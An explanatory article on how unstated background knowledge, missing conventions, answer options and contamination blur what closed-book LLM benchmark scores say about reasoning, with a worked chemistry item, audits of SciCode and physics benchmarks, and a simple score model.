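# Unstated background knowledge and reasoning in language model benchmark scores

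## What a test question can leave unsaid

Researchers compare large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly by giving them tests and counting the right answers. Many test questions depend on something the wording leaves out, such as the mass of an atom, a formula, or a convention about signs or units. A model that fails such a question may have lacked the missing information, or may have had it and made a mistake afterwards. The count of right answers is the same in both cases, so it is hard to tell from the count how well a model reasons.

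### Benchmarks and closed-book scores

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and an item is one question with its answer key, the response that counts as correct. The score is usually accuracy, which *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards institute NIST, describes as the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items. For some items the model writes its own answer, and for multiple-choice items it picks from a short list, usually one correct answer and several wrong ones.

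*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles, describes a benchmark's tasks and metrics as measurable stand-ins for more abstract capabilities. Evaluators use the term "measurement construct" for the capability they want to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government-backed evaluation bodies, gives "mathematical reasoning" as an example. The guide also advises evaluators to measure a construct's sub-components separately, if it has any. A single accuracy figure does not measure knowledge and reasoning separately.

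A closed-book score is a model's accuracy when it gets only the item's own text and no tools. The phrase goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020). Most earlier question-answering tests either gave the model a passage that contained the answer or let it search for one. The 2020 experiments gave it only the question, to find out how much it had stored in its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Parametric knowledge is what a model can draw from its weights, without documents or search.

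Researchers still use this set-up to test what a model knows. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asks models bare questions to see whether they remember little-known facts. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) measures parametric knowledge with eleven multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects from grade-school science to medicine, and shows the model only the question and its options. But developers also report scores on questions of this sort as evidence of reasoning, even though the procedure can be identical. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) includes MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions across many subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in its list of benchmarks called reasoning benchmarks.

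### Knowledge and reasoning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, distinguish knowledge retrieval from reasoning by how much the model must process the information. Retrieval means recalling a relevant fact or concept with little or no change. Reasoning means deriving something by combining or transforming available information, such as by inference, calculation or comparison. They treat the two as ends of a continuum because most tasks need some of each.

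Nwadike and colleagues reproduce one MMLU item that depends mostly on knowledge. The solver has to name the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something, and the answer is "appeal to ignorance". They point out that a person who had never seen the term could not normally derive it from the question.

They define reasoning more strictly than Wang and colleagues do, as a search through intermediate steps in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on the results of earlier steps. A calculation that follows a fixed procedure might not qualify. The broader definition seems more useful for the problem of missing information, since the difficulty arises whenever an answer requires recalling an input and doing any further work with it.

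### One item in full

*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a chemistry problem that omits a good deal of what the solver needs to know. The problem comes from SciReas, a suite the researchers assembled from ten public science benchmarks. They deliberately chose questions that require both "domain knowledge beyond the prompt" and several steps of reasoning. They read 20 sample questions from each candidate group and dropped the whole group if any of the 20 did not require both.

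In the problem, 49 g of potassium chlorate (KClO₃) decomposes, and the oxygen reacts with 10.8 g of a metal of 20% purity to form the metal's oxide. The solver must find how much carbon will turn the oxide back into pure metal. The metal is unnamed and described only as amphoteric, which means roughly that it reacts with both acids and bases, and as one of the most abundant metals in the Earth's crust. The options are 0.72 g, 0.36 g, 0.48 g and 0.06 g.

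The hints point to aluminium. Iron is abundant too, but chemists do not usually class it as amphoteric, and zinc is amphoteric but far scarcer. A fifth of 10.8 g is 2.16 g of metal. One mole of aluminium (the mole is the chemist's counting unit for atoms and molecules) weighs 27 g, so the sample holds 0.08 mol. Aluminium oxide is Al₂O₃, with two aluminium atoms in each unit, which makes 0.04 mol of oxide. If the carbon carries the oxygen away as carbon dioxide, the reaction is

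2 Al₂O₃ + 3 C → 4 Al + 3 CO₂

and 0.04 mol of oxide needs 0.06 mol of carbon. Carbon weighs 12 g per mole, so the answer is 0.72 g, the first option.

None of this needed the 49 g of potassium chlorate. The compound breaks down on heating into potassium chloride and oxygen, a standard college experiment that Moorpark College sets its chemistry students:

2 KClO₃ → 2 KCl + 3 O₂

The 49 g is 0.4 mol, which releases 0.6 mol of oxygen, ten times the 0.06 mol that the aluminium can take up. A careful solver checks this and then ignores the figure, but the model solution that Li and colleagues print starts with it.

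The text also leaves open what becomes of the carbon. If it leaves as carbon monoxide instead, the reaction is

Al₂O₃ + 3 C → 2 Al + 3 CO

and the same oxide needs 0.12 mol of carbon, or 1.44 g. That is not among the options.

The solver had to supply four kinds of knowledge that the question left out. The first was constants, which were the atomic masses of aluminium and carbon and three more constants for the oxygen check. The Moorpark students find theirs in a periodic table, which a model in a closed-book test does not have. The second was domain facts, such as which abundant metal is amphoteric and what its oxide contains. The third was formulas or procedures, here converting grams to moles, balancing an equation and checking which reactant runs out first. The fourth was conventions, here that "20% purity" means a fifth of the mass and that the carbon ends up as carbon dioxide.

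Unstated knowledge is a true fact, constant, formula or procedure that an item needs but its text does not give. Conventions can be more troublesome, because the answer key sometimes depends on a choice that neither the text nor any knowledge of the world settles. Such an item has a missing specification, which may make it faulty. Chemists could disagree about whether the choice of carbon gas is unstated knowledge or a missing specification.

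Li and colleagues compare the problem with one they filtered out, which asks which of four molecules has C3h symmetry, a particular pattern of rotation and reflection. The text of that question also omits nearly everything that matters, but a solver who can recall the structures has little to do except eliminate options. An accuracy score would count the two questions equally.

### What a wrong answer and a right answer hide

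Suppose a model picks 0.48 g. It may have taken aluminium oxide to be AlO, which is a gap in its knowledge. It may equally have known the correct formula and failed to balance the equation, allowing one carbon atom for each unit of oxide. The arithmetic comes to 0.48 g both ways. Several other slips also lead to a listed option:

| Slip | What failed | Carbon computed | Option it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
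| Writes the oxide as AlO | Domain fact | 0.48 g | 0.48 g |
| Allows one carbon atom per Al₂O₃ | Balancing the equation | 0.48 g | 0.48 g |
| Takes the metal for iron | Domain fact | 0.35 g | 0.36 g, the nearest |
| Halves the amount of aluminium twice | Arithmetic | 0.36 g | 0.36 g |
| Finds 0.06 mol and reads it as grams | Unit conversion | 0.06 g | 0.06 g |
| Assumes carbon monoxide | Convention | 1.44 g | 0.72 g, the nearest |

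An evaluator who sees only the chosen letter cannot tell the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth, but reading the model's work helps. For *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), Ran, Ma and colleagues built a benchmark of 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science, with no formulas in the text. They required models to answer by writing a program that the evaluators could run and inspect. In many of the failures, the model had the right formula but did not apply it consistently through a long calculation. A score alone would not have distinguished these failures from not knowing the formula.

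The last row of the table has the opposite problem. A solver who assumes carbon monoxide gets 1.44 g, which is not among the options, then notices that 0.72 g is exactly half and switches to carbon dioxide. The solver reaches the right answer by inferring the convention from the options.

Ran and colleagues measured how much this kind of help raises scores, using 670 problems from an existing multiple-choice benchmark. In one condition the model saw four options and returned a letter. In the other it saw no options and had to compute the answer in code. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with the options and 60.0% without them, and GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% and 49.6%. Lucky guesses, strict marking or defective answer keys could explain part of such a gap, so the researchers corrected for guessing, accepted computed values within 20% of the reference, and repeated the comparison without the problems that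 had defective keys. Options still added between 12 and 39 points, depending on the model and on whether those problems were included. Models often computed a badly wrong value and then chose the nearest option, and in the clearest cases they wrote that their own value was not among the options.

Having to write a working program might explain some of the gap for the weakest models. It probably doesn't explain the gap for the stronger ones, which did about equally well in code and in prose on the 436 problems in the team's own benchmark.

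Options can reveal the correct answer as well as a convention. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small language model learned to pick the correct answer from the options alone, and reached high accuracy on popular benchmarks. The options in the chlorate item contain a clue of this sort. A test-taker who knows that carbon's atomic mass is 12 might notice that 0.72 is twelve times 0.06, and guess that 0.72 is the answer in grams and 0.06 is a trap for people who stopped at moles.

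*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models given only the options sometimes infer the missing question and then solve it. This takes real skill, so such success is not always cheating. But the item's author meant to test a different skill, and a right answer reached this way is poor evidence that the model knew the fact the question needed.

### How this differs from contamination

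Contamination is a better-known reason to distrust a score. It occurs when a benchmark's items, often with their answers, end up in a model's training text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for it in four public base models, which are models that developers have not yet turned into assistants. The experimenters let each model keep writing after answering a question, and counted how many other items from the same test it reproduced in full, with the reference answers, although none was in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 34.6% of GPQA's main set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced nothing from either.

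When the experimenters marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and the model dropped from first to last of the four. The adjustment is severe, since ERNIE might have solved some of those items without the leak, but it leaves little doubt that leakage can decide a ranking.

A model that has memorised the answer to the chlorate item doesn't need to know the atomic mass of aluminium or do the calculation. Keeping a test private prevents this, but its questions can still depend on unstated knowledge. Anyone solving a new, unpublished problem of the same kind would still have to know that a mole of aluminium weighs 27 g.

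Background knowledge is hard to separate from contamination when the training data contain material close to the test item. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats a leaked item as only one way a score can be inflated. A model may also have been trained on the documents used to write the item, on the outcome of an event it was supposed to predict, or on so many similar problems that it can skip the intended reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues illustrate this last case with school mathematics. A model trained on three word problems of a certain style may have to reason to solve a fourth, but after 10,000 of them it may solve the next mostly by repeating a familiar procedure.

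Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only when it lets a system achieve the score through something other than the capability the evaluator claims to measure. By that standard, a model that learned atomic masses from a chemistry textbook has a fair advantage on a chemistry test. If someone offers the same score as a measure of reasoning, the textbook becomes a confounder, because another model might reason just as well but have read less chemistry.

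So part of the problem is what people claim the score shows. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* takes the view that, in measurement generally, validity is a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the test by itself. A closed-book score on items like the chlorate problem is reasonable evidence about knowledge and reasoning together, at least where the answers did not come from the options or from leaks. It is less clear how much anyone can infer from the score about reasoning alone.

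## Omitted facts, omitted specifications, and which omissions are faults

The chlorate problem leaves out an atomic mass, which any chemist can supply, but it also doesn't say whether the gas is carbon monoxide or carbon dioxide, and a chemist could reasonably assume either. A solver who fails because they don't know the mass has a gap in knowledge, while one who fails by assuming a different gas from the author may know just as much chemistry.

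One way to apply the distinction is to imagine several experts working separately from the same text. If they would all fill the gap in the same way, the item depends on unstated knowledge. If they would fill it differently and the answer key accepts only one version, the item is missing a specification, and more study would not help anyone answer it.

Two benchmark audits give rules for when an omission is a fault. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic fields. It requires the assumptions and conventions that a solver needs to be "either explicit or standard within the domain". *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had physicists re-grade six physics benchmarks. It counts a missing assumption as a fault if the intended answer depends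 on it and a reader cannot infer it unambiguously from the problem statement. Taken literally, the second rule is stricter, since a convention can be standard in a field even when nothing in the problem statement indicates it.

Even with a rule, experts cannot always decide. Zhai and colleagues left 689 of the 2,500 questions in an "uncertain" group for reasons including unresolved disagreement between experts and answers that would require non-standard assumptions.

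### Hard cases

One problem in PRISM-Physics, a benchmark that Ansari and colleagues audited, is to find how fast a diver hits the water after falling 10 m. The problem gives the acceleration due to gravity, g, as 9.8 m/s², so the speed, √(2gh), is 14.0 m/s. If it had omitted g, solvers would have had to supply the approximate value, which every physicist knows, and choose how many digits to use, which is a convention. Many physicists would use 9.81, and some would round to 10, which gives 14.1 m/s. The omission would do no harm if the grader accepted answers within a few per cent, but it would be a fault if the grader required four matching digits.

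Rounding matters more in SciCode, a benchmark of research-level problems for which models write numerical code. Evaluators run the code and compare its output with reference values, called "gold" answers. *SCICODE-VERIFIED* (Hu, Deng et al., 2026) reports five SciCode problems in which the leading digits of a physical constant are missing from the text. In problem 15, the reduced Planck constant, ħ, appears only as "times 10⁻³⁴". The intended value was 1.0545718 × 10⁻³⁴ J s. A solver who remembers the accepted value will match this to seven digits, so the missing digits are unstated background knowledge.

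Problems 27, 34 and 36 are missing the digits of the electron's charge. The intended value was 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ C in two of them and 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ C in the other. The accepted value is 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹ C, about 0.14% above 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ C. The comparison function that many SciCode tests use allows a relative difference of only 0.001% by default. If an answer is proportional to the charge, a solver could therefore fail by using the accepted value instead of the rounded one. The missing digits also specified how to round the charge, which a solver can't work out from knowledge of physics.

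Some conventions are standard only among a small group of specialists. Problem 22 involves spherical harmonics, functions that describe patterns on a sphere, which different authors define with different signs and scale factors. The reference values use the definition in one 2004 paper on the Helmholtz equation. Code that uses the definition in SciPy, a widely used scientific library, passes one of seven test cases. Someone who works with that paper's methods might find its definition obvious, but most physicists would not. The verdict under the rule about what is "standard within the domain" therefore depends on how narrowly one defines the domain.

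An omitted constant can be a missing specification even when its value is an established fact. Problem 77 simulates a fluid under controlled pressure, and the calculation needs the fluid's compressibility. The reference solution used the value for water, but a solver who knew the compressibility of every common liquid would still have no reason to choose water.

### What the SciCode audit found

Hu and colleagues checked all 65 of SciCode's test problems, with one specialist auditing each problem and another re-checking every fix. They dropped one problem because its text did not determine a unique answer. In the other 64 they catalogued 262 defects:

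| Defect | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified convention | 77 | Sign of the last column in a matrix factorisation |
| Wrong reference answer or formula | 33 | The payoff of a put option in a problem about a call option |
| Mismatch in a function's inputs or outputs | 29 | A function header with no place for its arguments |
| Test tied to one sequence of random numbers | 22 | A simulation that must repeat the author's random draws |
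| Truncated text or dropped constant | 20 | ħ without its leading digits |
| Broken cross-reference | 16 | "Defined in step", with no step number |
| Test that cannot tell right from wrong | 14 | Code that always returns zero passes |
| Tolerance too tight | 13 | A permitted relative difference of 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Trivially broken test | 12 | A misplaced bracket |
| Text contradicts the reference answer | 9 | A boundary excluded in the text and included in the answer |
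| Target that correct methods cannot reproduce | 9 | A simulation that had not settled when the author recorded it |
| Typing or formatting error | 8 | "fcous" for "focus" |

Of the 262, 192 could cause a correct solution to fail. Unspecified conventions are the largest group, with 77. By the labels in the audit's log, 65 of those 77 could make a correct solution fail, about a third of the 192.

The matrix example comes from SciCode's problem 74, on Householder QR, a standard method for splitting a matrix into two factors, Q and R. It applies reflections, each of which clears the entries below the diagonal in one column. The last column of a square matrix has no entries below the diagonal, so a further reflection there has nothing to clear. It just reverses the signs of R's bottom-right entry and of every number in Q's final column, and Q times R stays the same. Some programmers apply this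 reflection and others don't. SciCode's reference had −1.498 as the last diagonal entry of R, and solutions that gave +1.498 failed the test.

Other omissions are just as arbitrary to the solver. Problem 71 requires an entropy but doesn't specify bits or natural units, which differ by a factor of about 0.69. Problem 33 requires a number that has opposite signs in a material's two energy bands, without specifying which band. In problem 57, solvers look for the energy levels of a quantum oscillator by trying a series of energies. The exact lowest level is 1.0 in the problem's units, but the reference answer is about 1.0289, the first trial energy at which the solution changes shape. A solver who refined the estimate would get closer to the exact level but be marked wrong.

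Hu and colleagues corrected the problems and ran twelve recent models on both versions. SciCode divides its problems into steps, and the models solved 45–60% of the steps in the original version and 84–98% in the corrected one. A problem counts as solved only if every step passes, so one faulty step makes the whole problem fail. The share of whole problems solved rose from 9–27% to 69–92%.

Missing specifications probably account for a good part of this large change, but the scores alone do not show how much. The team also regraded code that models had written for the original problems, using the corrected tests. GPT-5.5's code had passed 160 of 287 steps, and the same code now passed 200. When GPT-5.5 wrote new code from the corrected text, it passed 273. Across the four models with full results, regrading the old code recovered only 20–35% of the improvement, and the rest came with the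 corrected text and a new attempt. Luck on the new attempt could explain a few of GPT-5.5's 73 additional steps, but hardly all of them. The split is approximate because some corrections changed the required form of the answers, and the old code could not match it.

Hu and colleagues say that they added only what a well-posed problem needs, but some of the additions look more like knowledge than specification. The log entry for problem 32 covers a formula for the stiffness of an optical trap, the speed of light, and whether a certain step size is absolute or relative. The whole entry is labelled an unspecified convention. Any physicist can supply the speed of light, and a specialist could probably supply the formula, but nobody could deduce whether the step size is absolute or relative. For problem 60, the team added standard correction formulas for a simulated fluid, which a specialist might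 also know.

So not all of the 77 conventions are missing specifications, and some of the gain may come from giving models facts they lacked. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because most entries concern matters such as array order, index numbering and grid spacing, and the models had SciCode's expert-written background notes in both runs. However, the reviewers were all authors of the study, so a second audit by outsiders would be useful.

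### How many of the errors in physics benchmarks are omissions

SciCode might be an extreme case because its automatic tests are unusually rigid. Ansari and colleagues studied benchmarks whose questions mostly ask for a final value, expression or choice. Their physicists sorted apparent failures into model errors, grader errors (a right answer marked wrong) and benchmark errors (a faulty question or answer key). They attributed 194 of the 308 cases to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model.

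The label "benchmark error" covers wrong answer keys and missing assumptions alike, and the researchers do not divide the 194 between them. Their examples contain both. They print one for each benchmark:

- In PRISM-Physics, a question asks for an electron's time of flight and gives no distance, speed or timing data.
- In CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, a question about interacting spins does not define the spin operators.
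- In CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, a question about a magnet omits the number of dimensions, and its answer key is wrong as well.
- In UGPhysics, a collection of undergraduate exercises, a question about a damped oscillator has a wrong key, unless the author meant to add "without overshoot".
- In PHYBench and in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the questions are complete and the answer keys are wrong.

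The CritPt omission changes the answer by a factor of four. The question sets the strength of the interaction to 1 and asks for the lowest energy. Physicists describe such spins either with Pauli matrices or with spin operators, which are half as large. Each term in the energy multiplies two of them, so switching to spin operators divides the energy by four. Both notations are common, so not saying which one applies is a missing specification by almost any standard.

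CritPt's official answers are not public, so the reviewers could only judge the questions and work out answers themselves. The 21 benchmark errors they recorded in 56 challenges must therefore be faults in the wording. Some may be ambiguities or contradictions rather than omissions, but incomplete questions are probably common even in tests written by specialists.

These faults in wording may affect scores less than their number suggests. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges before the reviewers repaired any wording, and 87.5% on the 54 that remained after they repaired 19 and removed two. The model apparently guessed the intended meaning much of the time. Its published CritPt score on all 70 challenges is 32.3%, and Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the difference to grading.

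Their other large gains need careful interpretation. For Humanity's Last Exam, they reviewed only the physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had repeatedly failed, and removed the 86 they judged faulty. The model's score rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the remaining 116. But 47.3% of 202 is about 96 right answers, which would be 83% of 116. Removing questions that the model usually fails could therefore produce the whole rise.

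CMT-Benchmark gives better evidence, because the reviewers repaired 29 of its 50 questions, removed only one, and kept the same grading method. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The repairs corrected wrong answer keys as well as missing assumptions, so this 26.2-point gain is also an upper limit on how much omissions lowered the score.

Physicists also disagreed about where the fault lay. Two reviewers independently labelled 196 of the rejected answers from four of the benchmarks, and they chose different labels for 56. In 19 of those disagreements, one reviewer blamed the question or its key and the other blamed the model. Not all of these disagreements were about omissions, but two competent people can differ on whether a question was incomplete or the solver should have known what was missing.

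### How often constants are the obstacle

Physical constants are the most obvious facts for a question to leave out, but they now seem to be a small problem for the best models. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, asked four models for 35 constants from CODATA, the standard international list of recommended values. The models initially scored 84%, but when the researchers read through the apparent errors, they found that the model had given the correct value in about 23 of 29 cases. The program that extracted the answers had dropped the power of ten from numbers written in forms such as 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹.

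With a better extraction program, the average was 95%. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 got all 35 right, DeepSeek v4 Pro missed three, and Qwen3-235B missed four. Some of the remaining mistakes were real and would ruin a calculation. For example, Qwen3-235B left out a factor of 10⁻⁸ in the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates a body's temperature to the heat it radiates.

Disagreements about convention appeared even in this simple test. The Sackur–Tetrode constant, used to calculate the entropy of a gas, has two tabulated values because chemists have used two standard pressures. The researchers' reference listed the older value, so they initially marked models wrong for giving the modern one.

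The same problem was much larger for band gaps, the energies that electrons need to conduct electricity in a material. The reference values came from an approximate calculation that gives results 1–2 electronvolts too low, while the models usually gave measured values. Of 116 apparent errors, 107 were correct measured values. When the researchers accepted either kind of value, the error rate fell from 34.6% to zero.

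The four models were less reliable on rare facts. Together they gave the right half-life for 98% of famous radioactive isotopes but only 44% of superheavy and exotic ones. They made no errors on the molecular formulas of well-known compounds, but 58% of the answers they gave for the most recently catalogued compounds were wrong. Two leading models are therefore unlikely to score differently because a question omits the speed of light, but they might if it omits the half-life of an obscure isotope. These tests asked for each fact directly, which is easier than noticing in the middle of a problem that one needs it.

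### What graders can do about different values

A grader can make many small omissions harmless by accepting more than one answer. In the atmospheric-science tests described earlier, Ran and colleagues accepted values within 20% of the reference, so a solver who takes g as 10 would still pass. But a solver who forgets a 10% correction would pass too.

Polat and colleagues used a more careful rule. For constants that now have exact values by definition, such as the speed of light, a model could give fewer digits than the reference, but every digit it gave had to be right. For measured constants, they allowed a difference as large as the official uncertainty or the change between the 2018 and 2022 lists, whichever was larger, so a model lost no credit for having learned the older values. The rule works well for a constant by itself, but it is less clear how much difference to allow in a long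 calculation, because a small change in an input can grow or shrink before the answer.

Tolerance does not help with signs or notation, where the difference can be as large as the answer itself. In these cases the evaluator can either state the convention in the question or accept every valid one. Hu and colleagues did both. They added the missing instruction to the Householder problem. For a problem about separating mixed signals, they rewrote the test to accept the outputs in any order and with either sign, since all of these are correct. Accepting every valid answer seems preferable where practical, because it changes nothing for the solver.

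Some benchmarks use a language model as a judge, which can recognise that two differently written answers agree. UGPhysics combines algebra software with an optional judge of this kind. Ansari and colleagues replaced its judge with a newer model and found that the grader rejected only three correct answers in a sample of 100 questions. PRISM-Physics grades by fixed rules, which rejected 48 correct answers in a sample of the same size. A judge still needs a sound answer key. In the UGPhysics sample, 18 of the 22 rejections were due to faulty questions or keys.

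None of these graders gives credit for answering that a question is incomplete. GPT-5.6-Sol received the time-of-flight question with no data and answered that the result could not be determined. The answer key listed 33 nanoseconds, so the model got no credit.

### Whether a test should demand knowledge

Nobody seems to defend leaving out specifications as a way of testing anything, but people disagree about whether a good test should depend on unstated knowledge.

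The argument for leaving background knowledge unstated is that expertise consists partly of knowing things. A physicist who studies how light scatters straight back from a layered material has to know that the momentum transferred is twice the photon's momentum. Colleagues asking for help would not normally state this. When Hu and colleagues withheld SciCode's background notes, models got that fact wrong. The researchers call this version, on which scores are lower, SciCode's "most realistic setting". If a laboratory wants to know whether a model can do such work, a test that supplies the fact will overstate the model's ability.

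Supplying knowledge can also remove some of the reasoning from a problem. Ansari and colleagues point out that physics involves choosing suitable assumptions as well as doing mathematics. A list of relevant facts spares the solver from identifying which facts matter, and that may be the hardest step. If the chlorate problem came with a note on the composition of aluminium oxide, the solver would no longer have to work out which metal was involved. SciCode's background notes sometimes go further and include a derivation, so success with them does not necessarily show that a model could have produced the derivation itself.

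GPQA, the graduate-level science test, is on this side of the dispute because specialist knowledge is part of its intended difficulty. Its full title describes the questions as "Google-proof", meaning roughly that a capable outsider should struggle even with a search engine.

A developer who sees a low score on a test that requires obscure facts cannot tell whether to improve the model's reasoning or train it on more textbooks. A wrong answer is much easier to interpret when the question is self-contained, meaning that its text supplies everything except the reasoning.

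PHYBench comes fairly close to this. One of its problems has three identical balls on a smooth table with a rope around them and a fourth ball on top, and asks for the tension in the rope. The text gives the weight of each ball as P, and the answer is (√6/18)P, so the solver doesn't need a value for g or have to decide how to round it. The questions supply their own data, but the solver still needs to know the laws of physics, such as how forces balance here or special relativity in another problem. Removing the need for that knowledge too would require inventing new laws.

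Symbolic answers also create a grading problem because one expression can take many forms. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in an equivalent form, P/(3√6), and PHYBench's automatic grader gave it no credit. Ansari and colleagues reviewed 56 PHYBench answers after repeated rejections and found that 40 were correct.

Both positions are reasonable for different purposes, but the argument from realism supports closed-book tests less well than it may seem to. Working scientists are expected to know the common facts of their field and where to look up the rest, so a realistic test would probably let the solver search.

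Search access is therefore a natural compromise, and Ansari and colleagues allowed some models to use tools on the benchmarks that specialists had written. But the score then also depends on the quality of the search. Polat and colleagues built an automatic look-up for chemical facts that found the right formula for all 141 molecules they tried, but returned a crystal structure for only 27 of 127 crystals. For rutile, a form of titanium dioxide, it returned the structure of a different form. Search can also turn up the question itself with its answer. It seldom settles a missing specification unless the solver happens to find the author's source.

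A compromise that takes less work is to provide a sheet of constants, like those handed out in school physics exams. Since the strongest models already know the common constants, the sheet's main benefit would be to fix the rounding, so that everyone uses the same value for the charge of the electron, whether 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ C or a longer one. The sheet could also list conventions, such as the base of logarithms and the definition of spin operators. It would do little for questions that depend on rare facts, because covering all such facts would take a reference book, and a short sheet that included the ones needed would hint at the answers.

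## How unstated knowledge changes the gap between two models

Suppose two models take the same closed-book test, in which every item is sound but needs a fact that its text leaves out. One model may score higher because it knows more of the facts, because it reasons better, or for both reasons. A simple formula describes how these advantages combine:

p = k·r + (1 − k)·g

The model's expected score is p, and k is the chance that it has the knowledge an item needs and recalls it in time to use it. If it does, r is the chance that it solves the item. r covers slightly more than reasoning, since a model can also fail by misreading the question. If the model lacks the knowledge, g is the chance that it still gets the right answer, by guessing among the options, remembering a leaked answer or finding a method that doesn't need the knowledge.

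Suppose a test has only four-option problems like the chlorate one. A model knows the necessary chemistry for 80% of them, solves 90% of those, and guesses blindly on the other 20%. It should score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 77%.

Psychologists have used models of this kind on human examinees for decades. *Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions* (Junker and Sijtsma, 2001) describes one called DINA. In DINA, someone who has every skill a task requires fails with probability 1 − r (a "slip"), and someone who lacks at least one of those skills succeeds with probability g (a "guess"). *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) applies the same equation to 2,765 language models and 903 hard mathematics problems, with 28 groups of mathematical skills in place of facts.

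The names "slip" and "guess" can mislead, because Junker and Sijtsma warn that real slips and guesses may be the least important reasons for an unexpected result. The task may be poorly worded, the list of required skills may be incomplete, or the examinee may have used another strategy. In data they re-analysed, 417 schoolchildren had to work out how two objects compared from comparisons with other objects. When the objects were disks of different sizes, many children seem to have looked at the disks instead of working out the answer.

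### Three cases

If lucky answers are impossible, g is zero and the score is just k times r. The table gives three pairs of imaginary models.

| Case | Model A | A's score | Model B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reasoners | k = 0.95, r = 0.9 | 85.5% | k = 0.70, r = 0.9 | 63% |
| Unequal reasoners who tie | k = 0.9, r = 0.6 | 54% | k = 0.6, r = 0.9 | 54% |
| Weaker reasoner ahead | k = 0.9, r = 0.7 | 63% | k = 0.6, r = 0.9 | 54% |

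The two models that reason equally well score 22.5 points apart, entirely because of knowledge. Anyone who treated the test as a measure of reasoning would wrongly conclude that one reasons much better than the other. In the tied case, A has the knowledge for 1.5 times as many items as B, but B solves a share 1.5 times as large of the items it has the knowledge for, so their scores are equal. When A's r rises from 0.6 to 0.7, A leads by nine points, although it is still clearly the worse reasoner.

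When g is zero, the gap equals the difference in r times the two models' average k, plus the difference in k times their average r. In the case where the weaker reasoner is ahead, A loses 15 points through reasoning and gains 24 through knowledge, for a net lead of nine points.

A tester could add the missing facts to the prompt and measure the score again. In the simplest version of the model, this sets k to 1, so the score rises from k·r to r. A, which led 63% to 54%, would then trail 70% to 90%. Supplying the facts should also help a less knowledgeable model by a larger factor, since that factor is 1/k. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports this pattern for three sizes of a small research model. A passage containing the answer multiplied accuracy on one set of factual questions by about 2.4 for the smallest size, 2.1 for the middle one and 1.9 for the largest.

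### What guessing does to the gap

Lucky guesses raise the score of the model that knows less by more, because it guesses on more items. If g is 0.25 for every model, the gap between the equal reasoners shrinks from 22.5 points to 16.25. The tie becomes a 7.5-point lead for B, and the weaker reasoner's lead falls from nine points to 1.5. The same two models' scores can therefore be further apart when they write answers than when they choose from a list.

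When scores are low, most of the right answers can be lucky guesses. *CLADE* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had to pick the disease a drug treats from one true option and four random ones. On facts missing from the drug's Wikipedia article, it was right 25.1% of the time, while blind guessing would give 20%. Let k be the share of these facts the model knows. If it always answers correctly when it knows the fact and guesses blindly otherwise, then k + (1 − k) × 0.2 = 0.251, and k is about 0.06. Roughly three quarters of its right answers would then be lucky guesses.

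Even this small figure may be too high. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) uses the same split between knowing and guessing, and points out that partial knowledge lowers the share of answers a model really knows. A model that can rule out two of five diseases has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly from the rest without knowing the answer.

### SciCode with and without its background notes

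SciCode, a benchmark of research-level coding problems, allows a partial test of the formula because each step comes with optional background notes written by an expert. Hu and colleagues ran five models on SciCode-Verified, their corrected version, with and without the notes.

| Model | Steps solved without notes | Steps solved with notes | Gain on steps, in points | Whole problems without notes | Whole problems with notes |
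|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 95.1% | 12.5 | 65.6% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.5% | 97.2% | 16.7 | 51.6% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.9% | 92.3% | 10.4 | 57.8% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 68.1% | 90.2% | 22.1 | 46.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 62.8% | 83.7% | 20.9 | 40.6% | 68.8% |

The figures for GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude each come from a single run, while those for the two DeepSeek models are averages of three. The DeepSeek runs with notes, and possibly the others, used an earlier version of the evaluation software.

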